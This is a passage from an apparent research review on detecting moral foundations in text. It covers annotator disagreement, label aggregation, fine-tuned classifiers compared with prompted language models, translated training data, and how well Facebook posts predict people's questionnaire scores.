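Hoover and colleagues used a majority rule, which they defined as at least half of the annotators, so two out of four were enough. Most of the election tweets had four annotators. In that set, 2,979 moral labels came from an even number of annotators, and 61 percent of those were ties. Requiring more than half would remove about 1,800 labels.

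The Dawid-Skene model, named after two statisticians, gives more weight to annotators who seem more reliable. The difficulty is that nobody knows the right answers, so the model has to estimate them together with each annotator's error rates. The usual procedure is:

1. Guess the label of each text, for example from the majority vote.
2. Use these guesses to estimate how often each annotator misses a foundation that is present, and how often they see one that is absent.
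3. Use the error rates to calculate the probability that each text expresses the foundation.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In step 3, the model calculates the probability that a text expresses the foundation, given the annotators' answers. It multiplies the share of texts that express the foundation by the probability of each annotator's answer if the foundation is present. It then calculates the corresponding product for absence and divides the first product by the sum of the two.

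Suppose that four annotators work independently, and that 20 percent of texts express loyalty. Each annotator finds loyalty half the time when it is present, and wrongly sees it in 8 percent of the texts that lack it. If one of the four says "yes" and three say "no", then:

present: 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.50³ = 0.0125

absent: 0.80 × 0.08 × 0.92³ ≈ 0.0498

probability of loyalty: 0.0125 / (0.0125 + 0.0498) ≈ 0.20

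One "yes" therefore leaves the probability where it was before anyone read the text, because the three "no" answers cancel it out. With two "yes" answers, the product for absence falls to 0.80 × 0.08² × 0.92² ≈ 0.0043, and the probability of loyalty rises to about 0.74. The "any annotator" rule marks loyalty as present in both texts.

In a set of 1,000 such texts, 200 would express loyalty and 800 would not. The simple voting rules would give these results:

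| Rule | Correctly marked, of 200 | Wrongly marked, of 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Any annotator | 188 | 227 |
| At least half | 138 | 28 |
| More than half | 63 | 2 |

The "any annotator" rule finds nearly every real case of loyalty, but it also applies the label to about 28 percent of the texts that don't express loyalty. More than half of its positive labels are wrong. Requiring more than half of the annotators to mark loyalty avoids almost all false positives but misses two-thirds of the real cases. Researchers test classifiers against such labels, so the choice of rule can also change which model scores highest.

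When all four annotators are equally reliable, the Dawid-Skene model picks the same texts as the "at least half" rule, if we count a probability above 0.5 as a "yes". The model is more useful when some annotators are more reliable than others. If the only "yes" comes from a cautious annotator who wrongly sees loyalty in 1 percent of texts without it, the probability of loyalty is 0.67. If it comes from someone who makes this mistake in 20 percent of such texts, the probability is 0.09.

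The error rates in this example are realistic. Skorski and Landowska estimate that human annotators miss a foundation 53 percent of the time and see one that is absent 10 percent of the time, averaged over the foundations and the three collections. Their version of the model adds a weak initial assumption that annotators are right more often than wrong. This assumption probably matters more for the news passages, because they average only 1.3 labelings each and annotators therefore overlap too little for their reliability to be estimated well.

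The model also assumes that every text has a correct label and that annotators make their mistakes independently. Both assumptions are doubtful here. If three liberal students overlook the same appeal to loyalty and a conservative notices it, the model will treat the conservative's answer as the probable error. Someone who "misses" half the cases may be careless, or may have a stricter idea of what counts as moral.

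### Moral outlook or labeling habit?

Instead of combining the answers, researchers can try to predict what each annotator will say. Ren and colleagues did this with the Twitter collection. They started with BERT, a language model that turns a tweet into a list of 768 numbers, and trained it to predict whether a given annotator had chosen the virtue, the vice or neither for each foundation. They compared three versions:

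- The baseline ignores who the annotator is, so it has to give the same answer for everyone who reads a tweet.
- The "bias-only" version adds three adjustments for each annotator, which make virtue, vice or neither more or less likely. They are the same for every tweet.
- The "linear" version gives each annotator their own set of 771 numbers for turning the content of a tweet into an answer. Annotators can therefore differ in what they respond to, as well as in how often they tick a box.

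The researchers measured macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for virtue, vice and neither, so the rare answers count as much as the common one. On tweets the models had not seen, the baseline scored 62.6, the bias-only version 66.8 and the linear version 72.8. Purity improved most, from 56.3 to 72.9, followed by authority, from 57.3 to 71.3. Ren and colleagues conclude that the binding foundations benefit more from modeling individual perspectives, but loyalty improved barely more than care.

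These results show that some of the disagreement is predictable, so it can't all be random error. Ren and colleagues describe what the model learned as the annotators' moral perspectives. An annotator might label more tweets as purity because purity matters more to them, but also because they tick boxes freely whatever the subject or understood the instructions differently.

Annotators' labeling habits explain at least part of the improvement. The bias-only version achieves about 40 percent of it with adjustments that don't depend on what a tweet says. When the researchers replaced these adjustments with how often each annotator used each label, the model did about as well. They note that the learned adjustments differ in size from these frequencies, and argue that the adjustments capture something more. They may, but the additional information need not reflect a moral outlook.

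The linear version is better evidence for differences in outlook because it lets annotators respond differently to the same content. However, different groups of annotators labeled largely separate sets of tweets, so some of what looks like a personal tendency may come from the topic. For example, 14 percent of the Hurricane Sandy tweets were labeled degradation, compared with 3 percent of the All Lives Matter tweets, so someone who mostly read about the hurricane would appear more inclined to use that label.

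Comparing people within a group partly avoids this problem. Two annotators who had read similar tweets both leaned toward harm and away from care. On fairness, one tended to see nothing and the other the virtue. This looks like a real difference between them, and it shows that a single tendency to say "yes" or "no" doesn't explain all their answers. We can't tell from this whether they have different values or just read the definition of fairness differently.

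The most direct test would be to compare what the model learned with the annotators' own MFQ scores. Hoover and colleagues collected these scores, but Ren and colleagues did not have access to them. Even with access, a correlation would have to reach about .55 to be statistically significant, because the original paper describes only 13 questionnaires. A better study would have a few hundred people with varied politics label the same tweets, both for moral content and for something nonmoral, such as sarcasm. If someone applies more labels than others in both tasks, that suggests a general habit of ticking more boxes. If the extra labels are confined to purity, and the person also scores high on purity in the questionnaire, their moral outlook is the more likely explanation.

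Modeling annotators individually can also make it harder to predict their combined label. When Ren and colleagues averaged the predictions for all 23 annotators to get one label per tweet, the linear version did substantially worse than the baseline at matching the combined human labels. They attribute this to having the model predict how annotators would label topics those annotators had never worked on. The benefit of modeling individuals may also be smaller on other datasets. Trager and colleagues found only modest gains from personalizing their models to the Reddit annotators, perhaps because they had chosen annotators who agreed with one another.

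*Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) found that it is easier to predict whether annotators will disagree about an argument than which labels each of them will choose. The annotators had labeled the arguments with Schwartz's values. One argument supports a multi-party system because it would bring in fresh ideas. One annotator linked it to universalism, and another to achievement and personal security.

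The researchers first predicted four annotators' labels separately and flagged an argument if the predictions differed. This method scored an F1 of 0.25 to 0.36 for finding disputed arguments, worse than the 0.51 for random guessing. Models trained directly on whether the annotators had disagreed scored up to 0.80. The comparison somewhat favors these direct models, because the researchers balanced the training data only for them. They acknowledge that their method cannot separate real differences in interpretation from careless labeling.

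### Disagreement about whether a text is moral at all

Annotators often agree on the kind of moral concern once they agree that there is one. In *EMONA*, Lei, Miah and colleagues (2024) had five annotators label individual events in news articles, such as a politician's attack or a promise. The average kappa between two annotators was 0.53 for whether an event carried a moral judgment and 0.72 for which of the ten virtues and vices applied to events they had identified as moral. This suggests that much of the disagreement in the larger collections is also about how strong a moral signal must be to count.

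This threshold depends partly on training. For *The Moralization Corpus*, Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025) collected 11,503 German passages from sources such as parliamentary debates, newspapers and online discussions, each containing at least one word from a list of moral terms. They wanted to find moralizing speech, which they define as using a moral value to support a demand. By this definition, a passage that accuses a mayor of ignoring child poverty while spending money on prestige projects is moralizing, but one that describes how researchers collected data on child poverty is not, although it contains the same moral term.

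Two annotators with a background in linguistics agreed fairly well on this distinction, with a kappa of 0.71. But when three experts reviewed the test passages that had been labeled neutral, they found another 278 cases of moralizing. In the final data, 45 percent of the test passages are labeled moralizing, compared with 18 percent of the rest. Becker and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to this extra review.

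Becker and colleagues also gave the same 150 passages and detailed instructions to two student assistants, three experts from the project and several language models. The students found moralizing in 23 to 24 percent of the passages, the experts in 38 percent on average, and the models in 59 percent. The experts also agreed more with one another than the students did. Becker and colleagues think that working on the project had taught the experts a broader definition of moralizing than the everyday one. If so, the gap between students and experts has little to do with their values, and the experts agreed more partly because they had learned from the same project.

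### What a label records

A label in these collections records that a particular reader, with particular instructions, saw a moral concern in a text. After aggregation, it records that enough readers did so to satisfy the rule. Neither measures what the writer values. Hoover and colleagues warn in their coding guide that moral signals can be "ingenuous or disingenuous", and they tell annotators to avoid unfounded speculation about an author's intent. A purity label on the mayoral candidate's line about sacred waters would therefore be correct whatever the candidate believes.

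The same applies to a classifier trained on the labels. One trained on the Twitter collection learns, at best, to predict how a small group of mostly liberal students would read a tweet. More tweets labeled by the same students would make its predictions of their judgments more precise but would add no information about the people who wrote the tweets.

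## Trained classifiers and prompted language models compared

Researchers can label moral foundations in new texts by fine-tuning a language model on thousands of texts that people have labeled, or by prompting a large language model with a description of the task. Prompting requires labeled texts only to check the answers. Studies published between 2023 and 2026 disagree about which method works better, largely because they tested the methods on different texts and against different labels.

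### How a fine-tuned classifier works

Mformer, which Nguyen and colleagues built in 2023, starts from RoBERTa, a language model that had already learned general patterns of English by filling in missing words. Fine-tuning teaches it to recognize a foundation:

1. The model splits a text into word pieces and puts a special marker in front of them.
2. Twelve layers of calculation update the numbers that stand for each piece, using the pieces around it. By the end, the marker carries 768 numbers that summarize the whole text.
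3. A small added network turns these numbers into two probabilities, one for "the foundation is present" and one for "it is absent".
4. The training program compares the probabilities with the human label and adjusts the model's numbers slightly to reduce the error. It then moves on to other texts.

Neighboring words affect the result in step 2, so the classifier, unlike a lexicon, can treat "father" differently in a post about obedience than in a post about a birthday.

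Nguyen and colleagues trained five such classifiers, one for each foundation, on nine-tenths of the 87,135 texts in the Twitter, Reddit and news collections. The classifiers reached an AUC of 0.83 to 0.85 on the remaining tenth, compared with 0.76 to 0.81 for a simpler classifier using ready-made sentence embeddings. They did best on tweets (up to 0.91) and worst on news sentences (0.71 to 0.75). The researchers suspect that the news labels are noisier, because they had split the highlighted passages into sentences and counted a sentence as positive if any part of it was highlighted. They also tried one shared model with five outputs, which needs less computation to train and less storage, but its AUC was 11 to 19 percent lower.

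Preniqi, Ghinassi and colleagues (2024), in *MoralBERT*, fine-tuned a similar model, BERT, on 39,628 posts from Twitter, Reddit and Facebook. The Facebook posts argue about vaccination. MoralBERT's labels follow the majority rule instead of Mformer's "any annotator" rule, which makes positive labels rare. Only 2,008 of the posts, about 5 percent, express purity, so a model could be right 95 percent of the time by always answering "no". The researchers prevented this by giving each text a weight during training:

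penalty = −*w* × ln(*p*), with *w* = *N* / *N*ᶜ

Here *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct answer, *N* is the number of texts, and *N*ᶜ is the number of texts with the same label as this text. The weight is about 19.7 for a post with the purity label and 1.05 for a post without it. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.3, the penalty is about 23.7 for the purity post and 1.3 for the other.

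Preniqi and colleagues also found that separate models for each foundation did better than one shared model. Within the three platforms, the separate models improved F1 by 32 percent over a lexicon and an older kind of classifier, compared with 29 percent for the shared model.

### New topics and new kinds of text

All of these scores are in-domain, and they fall when the texts change. Skórski and Landowska (2025), in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, measured the drop with DeBERTa, a newer relative of BERT. They tested it on the kind of text it had been trained on, and then on the other kind:

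| AUC (2025) | Tweets, after training on tweets | Tweets, after training on Reddit | Reddit, after training on Reddit | Reddit, after training on tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Fairness | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Loyalty | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Authority | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Purity | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

Performance drops most for loyalty in both directions. A classifier applied to new texts is still far better than a word count, but loses much of its advantage.

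One reason is that people express the same foundation in different words when they discuss different topics. In *What does a Text Classifier Learn about Morality?*, Liscio, Araque and colleagues (2023) trained separate classifiers on the seven topics of the Twitter collection and calculated how strongly each word pushed a prediction toward each virtue or vice. Words such as "overthrow" and "mayhem" signaled subversion, the vice side of authority, in the All Lives Matter tweets, while words such as "encourage" and "defiance" signaled it in the Black Lives Matter tweets. A classifier trained only on tweets that describe subversion as mayhem may not recognize it when the writer approves of it.

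A foundation's frequency also varies by topic. Authority was marked by at least one annotator in 66 percent of the #MeToo tweets and 18 percent of those about the 2016 election. A cutoff that works for one topic will therefore flag too many or too few tweets in the other.

Preniqi and colleagues tried to make MoralBERT less dependent on which platform a text comes from. They added a second classifier that uses the same internal representation as the moral classifier to predict whether a text comes from Twitter, Reddit or Facebook, and they trained the shared part of the model to make that prediction fail. In theory, the representation then keeps only what moral language on the three platforms has in common. They concluded that such techniques still need work before a classifier transfers well from one platform to another.

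Nguyen and colleagues tested Mformer on four collections that are even less like its training data. Its AUC was 0.81 to 0.86 on arguments from debate websites. On short vignettes written by psychologists, each describing a violation of one foundation, it ranged from 0.75 for loyalty to 0.95 for authority. Mformer misclassified a vignette about a cheerleader who boos her own school's team as authority instead of loyalty. On two sets of one-line rules about how to behave, the AUC was only 0.65 to 0.80. Some of these errors may be due to the labels. For example, Mformer gave a high care score to a rule that people should "temper honesty with compassion", which counted as an error because the annotators hadn't marked care.

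### Asking for all the foundations at once

Large language models are trained on far more varied text than any moral corpus contains, so they might handle new material better than fine-tuned classifiers do. Earlier studies had asked them about one foundation at a time and found that they performed worse than those classifiers. In 2025, Chen and colleagues showed that this was partly because of how the models were prompted. Their method, MoVa, lists all five foundations in one prompt and has the model mark each one 1 or 0. With GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, this raised F1 on the Reddit comments by 0.03 to 0.25 compared with asking about each foundation separately.

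Chen and colleagues think that the single prompt helps because the labels depend on one another. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, and each piece depends on the earlier ones. When it labels authority, it therefore estimates P(authority | text, its earlier answers) rather than P(authority | text). In the three training collections, all ten pairs of foundations occur together more often than chance predicts, with correlations from 0.12 for care and authority to 0.24 for loyalty and purity. These correlations are modest but still informative. Loyalty appears in 24 percent of the texts, and its 0.24 correlation with purity implies that it appears in about 46 percent of those that express purity.

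To test the idea, the researchers went back to separate questions but gave the model MoVa's answers for the other four foundations:

| F1 on Reddit comments, GPT-4o mini (2025) | Separate questions | Separate questions plus the other four answers |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Fairness | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Loyalty | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Authority | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Purity | 0.26 | 0.35 |

The improvement is large, but another result from Chen and colleagues counts against the explanation that the model relied on its earlier answers. If it did, it should do worse on whichever foundation comes first. When they changed the order so that each foundation came first once, the AUC on tweets varied by only about 0.01. Seeing the whole list may matter more than having answered part of it. Also, only the combined prompt describes the text as "morality-related". That description, or an indication that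 another foundation is present, may make the model more likely to answer "yes". A fairer comparison would put the same introduction before the separate questions.

Adding definitions or examples to the combined prompt brought no significant improvement, and asking the model to explain its reasoning first made the labels worse. Combining the foundations helped here, although it hurt Mformer and MoralBERT. Training a shared classifier means finding one set of weights that serves all five foundations, while prompting leaves the model's weights unchanged.

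Mformer was still better on the kinds of text it was trained on, with an average AUC of 0.89 on tweets against 0.77 for MoVa. On new kinds of text, MoVa did significantly better than Mformer on the vignettes and both sets of rules, and about equally well on the debate arguments. Fine-tuning GPT-4o mini on 50 or 300 examples often made it worse on new kinds of text. With 30,000 examples it beat Mformer in 17 of 20 comparisons, but GPT-4o mini with the MoVa prompt and no fine-tuning had the best score in 12 of the 20.

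Prompting also makes it easy to add a category. To detect liberty, Chen and colleagues only had to name it in the prompt, and the model made a single mistake on the vignettes (F1 of 0.97). A fine-tuned classifier would have needed new labeled texts. But the vignettes are an easy test. There are only 132, each was written to concern one foundation, and psychologists published them in 2015, so they may have been in the model's training data.

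### Opposite results for the same model

*The Moral Gap* and *Beyond Human Judgment*, both published by Skorski and Landowska in 2025, tested Claude Sonnet 4, a model that Anthropic released that May, on the Twitter collection. They came to opposite conclusions. Here are the results for loyalty:

| | *The Moral Gap* | *Beyond Human Judgment* |
|---|---|---|
| Labels treated as correct | Any annotator | Dawid-Skene model |
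| Loyalty tweets that Sonnet 4 missed | 68% | 20% |
| Other tweets that it wrongly flagged | 8% | 19% |
| Comparison | Fine-tuned DeBERTa: missed 27%, wrongly flagged 16% | Average human annotator: missed 47%, wrongly flagged 9% |

*The Moral Gap* concludes that language models systematically overlook moral content and that fine-tuning still works better, while *Beyond Human Judgment* concludes that language models overlook much less than people do. When identifying tweets about loyalty, Sonnet 4 had higher balanced accuracy than 79 percent of the human annotators. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of loyalty tweets correctly identified and the share of other tweets correctly excluded.

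The labels explain much of the reversal. In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 texts express loyalty, and four annotators label each text. The "any annotator" rule marks 415 texts, of which 188 are real cases and 227 are false ones. Suppose a language model finds 80 percent of the real cases and wrongly flags 19 percent of the other texts, as Sonnet 4 did in *Beyond Human Judgment*. If its mistakes are unrelated to those of the annotators, it will flag about 150 of the 188 real cases and 43 of the 227 false ones. It then misses 20 percent of the real cases but about 53 percent of the texts marked by the "any annotator" rule, mostly because it correctly leaves out texts that a lone annotator marked by mistake.

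The rarer loyalty really is, the larger this effect becomes. But it can't be the whole explanation, because a labeling rule changes which answers count as correct, not how many tweets the model flags. In 31 percent of the tweets, at least one annotator saw loyalty. Given the error rates in *The Moral Gap*, Sonnet 4 must have flagged about 16 percent of all tweets for loyalty in that study. In *Beyond Human Judgment*, it flagged 19 percent of the tweets without loyalty and 80 percent of those with it, so it flagged at least 19 percent overall, more than in *The Moral Gap*. The same calculation shows a difference for authority, but for care, fairness and purity, the model may have answered similarly in both studies.

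The most likely cause is the prompt. *Beyond Human Judgment* used a short one that asks the model to mark each foundation as true if the text expresses its values. *The Moral Gap* does not print its prompts, but it shows how much they affect the results. With a more elaborate prompt that encouraged the model to find more, Sonnet 4 missed 42 percent of purity tweets instead of 65 percent, but it wrongly flagged 22 percent of other tweets instead of 10 percent. For loyalty, the share it missed fell only from 68 to 61 percent.

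*Beyond Human Judgment* added the language model to the Dawid-Skene model as one more annotator, so its answers helped determine the correct labels. If one of four people sees loyalty in a text, the probability of loyalty is 0.20 with the error rates used in the earlier example. If a language model with the error rates above then answers "yes", the two products become 0.0125 × 0.80 and 0.0498 × 0.19, and the probability rises to 0.51. If it answers "no", the probability falls to 0.06. On such a text, the language model's answer determines the label used to grade it. Human annotators benefit in the same way, but a "no" from someone who misses half the cases counts for less.

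Skorski and Landowska also asked an independent expert to review posts in which the language model had labeled much more moral content than the annotators had. The expert agreed with the model's labels in most cases. This is evidence that annotators miss moral content, but a sample chosen this way can't show what the model missed. Some of the model's labels also seem too broad. It assigned all five foundations to a comment that criticizes a therapist for breaking a patient's confidence, and its reason for including purity was that the comment treats confidentiality as sacred.

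Finally, one paper compared the language model with a fine-tuned classifier and the other compared it with individual annotators. A language model can do worse than the classifier and still do better than most annotators. The classifier, DeBERTa, was trained on thousands of labels made under the "any annotator" rule and tested under the same rule. Choosing a different cutoff would not have closed the gap, since Skórski and Landowska found that DeBERTa detected more moral content at the same rate of false alarms. But much of its lead depended on training with texts from the same collection. Its average F1 on tweets was 0.74 after training on tweets and 0.60 after training on Reddit comments. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier model with the more elaborate prompt, scored 0.59 without training on either.

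### CHARM and the attempt to build in psychology

*Less Is Moral* (Fu and Rizoiu, September 2026) presented CHARM, a fine-tuned classifier meant to hold up better on new texts. It starts from Llama 3.1, an openly available language model with 8 billion parameters. In the first stage, the researchers keep these parameters fixed and train a small set of added ones, equal to about half a percent of the total, to recognize the five foundations. They use 30 percent of the training texts from the Twitter, Reddit and news collections, along with 3,245 tweets in English, Portuguese, Italian and Persian from MFTCXplain, a newer collection whose annotators recorded whether each tweet was hate speech and which words justified their moral labels.

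In a second stage, Fu and Rizoiu freeze this model and train three further components on MFTCXplain alone.

The first finds the words that matter. It learns from the annotators' highlights to predict which words a person would give as the reason for a label. CHARM then averages the numbers for all the words in the text, with weights that combine this prediction with the language model's own attention:

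weight = (1 − α) × attention weight + α × highlight weight

Training also sets α. For example, if α were 0.4, a word with an attention weight of 0.05 and a highlight weight of 0.20 would get a combined weight of 0.11 (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.20).

Another component of CHARM uses the theory of Morality as Cooperation. The eMACD lexicon scores the text on the theory's seven domains, and CHARM multiplies each score by a rating of how positive or negative the wording is. It then calculates how much weight to give each domain for each of the ten virtues and vices. For loyalty, for example, the group loyalty score might get the most weight. CHARM then merges the result with the summary of the text.

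The last component estimates the probability that the text is hate speech, and uses it to stretch and shift the numbers in the summary:

new value = old value × (1 + γ) + β

Both γ and β depend on that probability, so the same words can receive different moral labels in a hateful text and a harmless one. CHARM then outputs ten probabilities, one for each virtue and vice.

This table gives the average AUC over the foundations. The MoVa scores come from GPT-4o mini.

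| Texts | Mformer (2023) | MoVa (2025) | CHARM (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Reddit comments | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| News | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| MFTCXplain | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Debate arguments | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| One-line rules | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Rules based on chatbot replies | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Psychology vignettes | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Brazilian Instagram comments | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

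CHARM was trained on texts from the first four collections, and its largest leads over MoVa are on three of these. It beats Mformer on all five new collections, but against MoVa it wins on two, loses on two and ties on one. One of the wins, on the one-line rules, is doubtful because CHARM has a slightly higher AUC than MoVa but a lower F1 (0.46 against 0.52). CHARM loses most clearly on the vignettes. Fu and Rizoiu suggest that training on opinionated posts and news prepares a model poorly for more abstract material.

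CHARM's gains over Mformer on new texts come from its three components rather than from a larger language model. When the researchers removed all three, the AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.78 on the debate arguments and from 0.89 to 0.82 on the vignettes, about the same as Mformer or worse. The highlights also made the predictions easier to check. The overlap between the words CHARM relied on and the words people had marked rose from 0.14 to 0.62, where 1 is a perfect match.

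The case for Morality as Cooperation is less clear. Removing it lowered AUC by 0.07 on both the debate arguments and the vignettes, but raised it by 0.02 on both sets of rules. Fu and Rizoiu call it the strongest aid to generalization based on F1, which fell on all four datasets without it. F1 depends on the chosen cutoff, so part of the benefit may come from scores that fit that cutoff better rather than from more accurate ranking of texts.

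A further test raises doubts about CHARM's robustness. When the researchers left the Reddit collection out of training, its AUC fell to 0.55 on Reddit comments and 0.53 on the vignettes, barely better than guessing. DeBERTa, trained only on tweets, scored 0.75 to 0.82 on Reddit comments in 2025. CHARM's good results on new texts evidently depend on this particular mixture of training data.

The comparison with prompting also goes out of date quickly. Fu and Rizoiu prompted GPT-4o mini, which was two years old when they published their results, and Qwen2.5-32B, which was released in the same year as GPT-4o mini. On the vignettes, Qwen2.5-32B had a higher F1 (0.79) than CHARM (0.67) or MoVa (0.69). *The Moral Gap* and *Beyond Human Judgment* tested language models from 2024 and 2025. None of these scores is good evidence of what a model released in 2026 can do with the same prompt, and a researcher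 can switch to a newer model without labeling or training anything.

### Translating labeled texts

Almost all the labeled texts are in English. Labeling tens of thousands of posts in another language is slow and expensive, so Skórski (2026), in *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, tested machine translation as an alternative. He used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to translate 51,744 tweets and Reddit comments into Polish for about $200 and kept the original labels. If translation destroyed the moral signals, a classifier trained and tested on the Polish versions should do much worse than one trained and tested on the English originals.

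It did only slightly worse. These are the AUC scores of a simple classifier that uses sentence embeddings designed to work across languages:

| AUC (2026) | English tweets | Polish tweets | English Reddit | Polish Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.845 | 0.835 | 0.850 | 0.843 |
| Fairness | 0.843 | 0.830 | 0.776 | 0.771 |
| Loyalty | 0.806 | 0.792 | 0.785 | 0.775 |
| Authority | 0.837 | 0.818 | 0.801 | 0.785 |
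| Purity | 0.813 | 0.802 | 0.766 | 0.765 |

The gap was wider for some topics, up to 0.047 for authority in the All Lives Matter tweets. On the tweets from a hate speech study, the gap was close to zero for care, fairness and authority and 0.021 for loyalty and purity. These small gaps are weak evidence about the translation, because the classifier did little better than guessing in either language (0.51 to 0.60). When Skórski fine-tuned a full language model instead, the English and Polish versions also scored within 0.02 of each other in the examples he reports.

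The translations were good but not perfect. In one Reddit post, a neutral phrase about sleeping with someone became crude in Polish. The translator also had instructions to leave hashtags in English, so a translated tweet may still contain #BlackLivesMatter or #MeToo. Since the hashtag reveals the topic, and foundations vary a lot by topic, it could help the classifier even where the translation lost the sentence's moral tone.

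Skórski attributes the larger gap for authority to real differences in how Poles express it. His data can't show this, because no Polish writer produced any of the posts. They were originally written in English, many about American events, and their labels record what English-speaking annotators saw in them. Polish readers might see loyalty where the annotators saw authority, or nothing moral at all, and the labels would stay the same. The study therefore supports the narrower conclusion that the words a classifier uses to predict the annotators' labels mostly have recognizable Polish equivalents.

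The Brazilian comments in CHARM's table test another language more directly, since Brazilians wrote them in Portuguese. CHARM's AUC of 0.82 on them is encouraging, although some of its training tweets were also in Portuguese and its F1 was only 0.38. For Polish, Skórski proposes having native speakers relabel a sample of the translated posts. That would show whether Polish readers see the same concerns in them, but studying how Poles write about right and wrong would require annotating posts written by Poles.

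## Do people's words match their own questionnaire answers?

The classifiers in the previous section learned to predict what readers see in a text. Testing whether a text also reveals its writer's values requires writing and questionnaire answers from the same people. Kennedy, Atari and colleagues (2021) made the most direct comparison of this kind in *Moral concerns are differentially observable in language*. They found that people's Facebook posts contain some information about their moral concerns, but far too little to judge an individual by.

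### Predicting MFQ scores from Facebook posts

The participants were volunteers who had filled in the MFQ, the survey of how much each foundation matters to a person, on the research website YourMorals.org. They also let Kennedy and colleagues download their Facebook status updates. The researchers started with 4,414 people, excluded anyone outside the ages of 18 to 65, removed posts that were very short or not in English, and then dropped people with fewer than 10 posts left. This left 2,691 people and 107,798 posts, an average of 40 posts and 1,158 words per person.

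The researchers tried nine ways of turning each person's posts into numbers. Four of them used the moral dictionaries MFD and MFD 2.0, either counting words or measuring similarity with DDR. The other five were general measures of language:

- LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a dictionary whose 73 categories include pronouns, family and negative emotion. The researchers used it both for counting and with DDR.
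- A topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together. It found 300 such groups, and each person got a score for how much they wrote about each one.
- GloVe, a word embedding. The researchers averaged the vectors of all the words a person had written.
- BERT, which gives a word different vectors in different contexts. The researchers averaged these too.

The researchers then trained a regression model to predict MFQ scores from these numbers. They used four-fifths of the participants for training and the remaining fifth for testing, rotating the groups so that every prediction was for someone outside the training set. They repeated this ten times with different splits.

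They measured success with R-squared, which compares the model's errors with those of someone who guesses the average score for everybody:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the model) / (sum of squared errors when guessing the average)

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the model does no better than guessing the average. On new people it can even be negative, if the model does worse than that. Here are the results for the general measures:

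| R², in percent | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIWC, counting | 4.0 | 0.7 | 8.3 | 13.7 | 16.8 |
| LIWC, similarity | 5.7 | 2.4 | 8.0 | 13.7 | 16.5 |
| Topic model | 5.9 | 1.2 | 8.8 | 15.6 | 17.2 |
| GloVe | 7.2 | 2.9 | 10.9 | 17.7 | 20.0 |
| BERT | 8.8 | 3.2 | 11.7 | 18.8 | 20.9 |

(Another version of the paper's abstract gives 0.04 for fairness instead of 0.032, which makes no practical difference.)

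Purity was the easiest foundation to predict and fairness the hardest, with every method. Part of the gap could come from the questionnaire. If people's answers to the six fairness questions don't agree well with one another, their fairness score is partly noise, and no text could predict it fully. The usual measure of this agreement was .64 for fairness, .78 for authority and .87 for purity. If these figures are treated as the highest possible R², BERT reached 5 percent of the maximum for fairness and 24 percent for both authority and purity. Noise in the questionnaire may therefore explain why authority trails purity, but not why fairness is so far behind. Kennedy and colleagues point out that care and fairness scores vary less between people than scores on the binding foundations do, and are less closely tied to political ideology.

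### What these numbers mean for one person

An R² of 21 percent may sound like being right about a fifth of the people, but it doesn't mean that. It can be translated into three more intuitive numbers:

- The correlation between predicted and actual scores is about r = √R².
- The typical error shrinks by 1 − √(1 − R²), compared with guessing the average.
- If the scores follow a bell curve, the model places a share of ½ + arcsin(r)/π of people on the correct side of the median (with the angle in radians). Guessing would get half of them right.

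For BERT, this gives:

| | Correlation | Reduction in typical error | Correct side of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.30 | 5% | 60% |
| Fairness | 0.18 | 2% | 56% |
| Loyalty | 0.34 | 6% | 61% |
| Authority | 0.43 | 10% | 64% |
| Purity | 0.46 | 11% | 65% |

Suppose that predicting the average purity score for everyone gives a typical error of 7 points on the 30-point scale. Using BERT on 40 Facebook posts per person would reduce the typical error to about 6.2 points. If a campaign used the model to divide people into those with high and low purity scores, it would put about 35 out of 100 in the wrong half. For fairness scores, it would put about 44 in the wrong half, which is only slightly better than the 50 expected from random assignment.

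The same predictions are more useful for comparing groups. Random errors mostly cancel out when a researcher averages the predictions for thousands of people in each group. But errors remain if the model relies on something that only correlates with a moral concern, such as a regional way of talking.

### Moral words or everyday talk?

The moral dictionaries did worse than the general measures:

| R², in percent | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
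|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFD, counting | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| MFD 2.0, counting | 2.7 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 10.0 |
| MFD, similarity | 4.8 | 0.9 | 4.9 | 7.2 | 8.2 |
| MFD 2.0, similarity | 3.0 | −0.3 | 6.1 | 8.0 | 10.1 |

Counting words with the original MFD explains at most 2.2 percent of the variation in any of the five scores. One reason is that people rarely use moral language. It appeared in only 2.2 percent of Facebook posts in research described in PsyPost's *Everyday talk contains less moral content than assumed study finds*. At that rate, someone with 40 posts would have written about one that contained moral language.

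Even these modest figures may overstate how well the dictionaries work, because the regression could use all of a dictionary's categories at once. Purity words may have helped to predict authority scores, for example. In a second analysis, Kennedy and colleagues therefore tested whether people who care more about a foundation use more of its words, holding their other four scores constant. A purity score one standard deviation higher went with about 42 percent more words from the virtue side of purity. The corresponding figures were 18 percent for care and 11 percent for fairness. But people with higher loyalty or authority scores did not use more loyalty or authority words.

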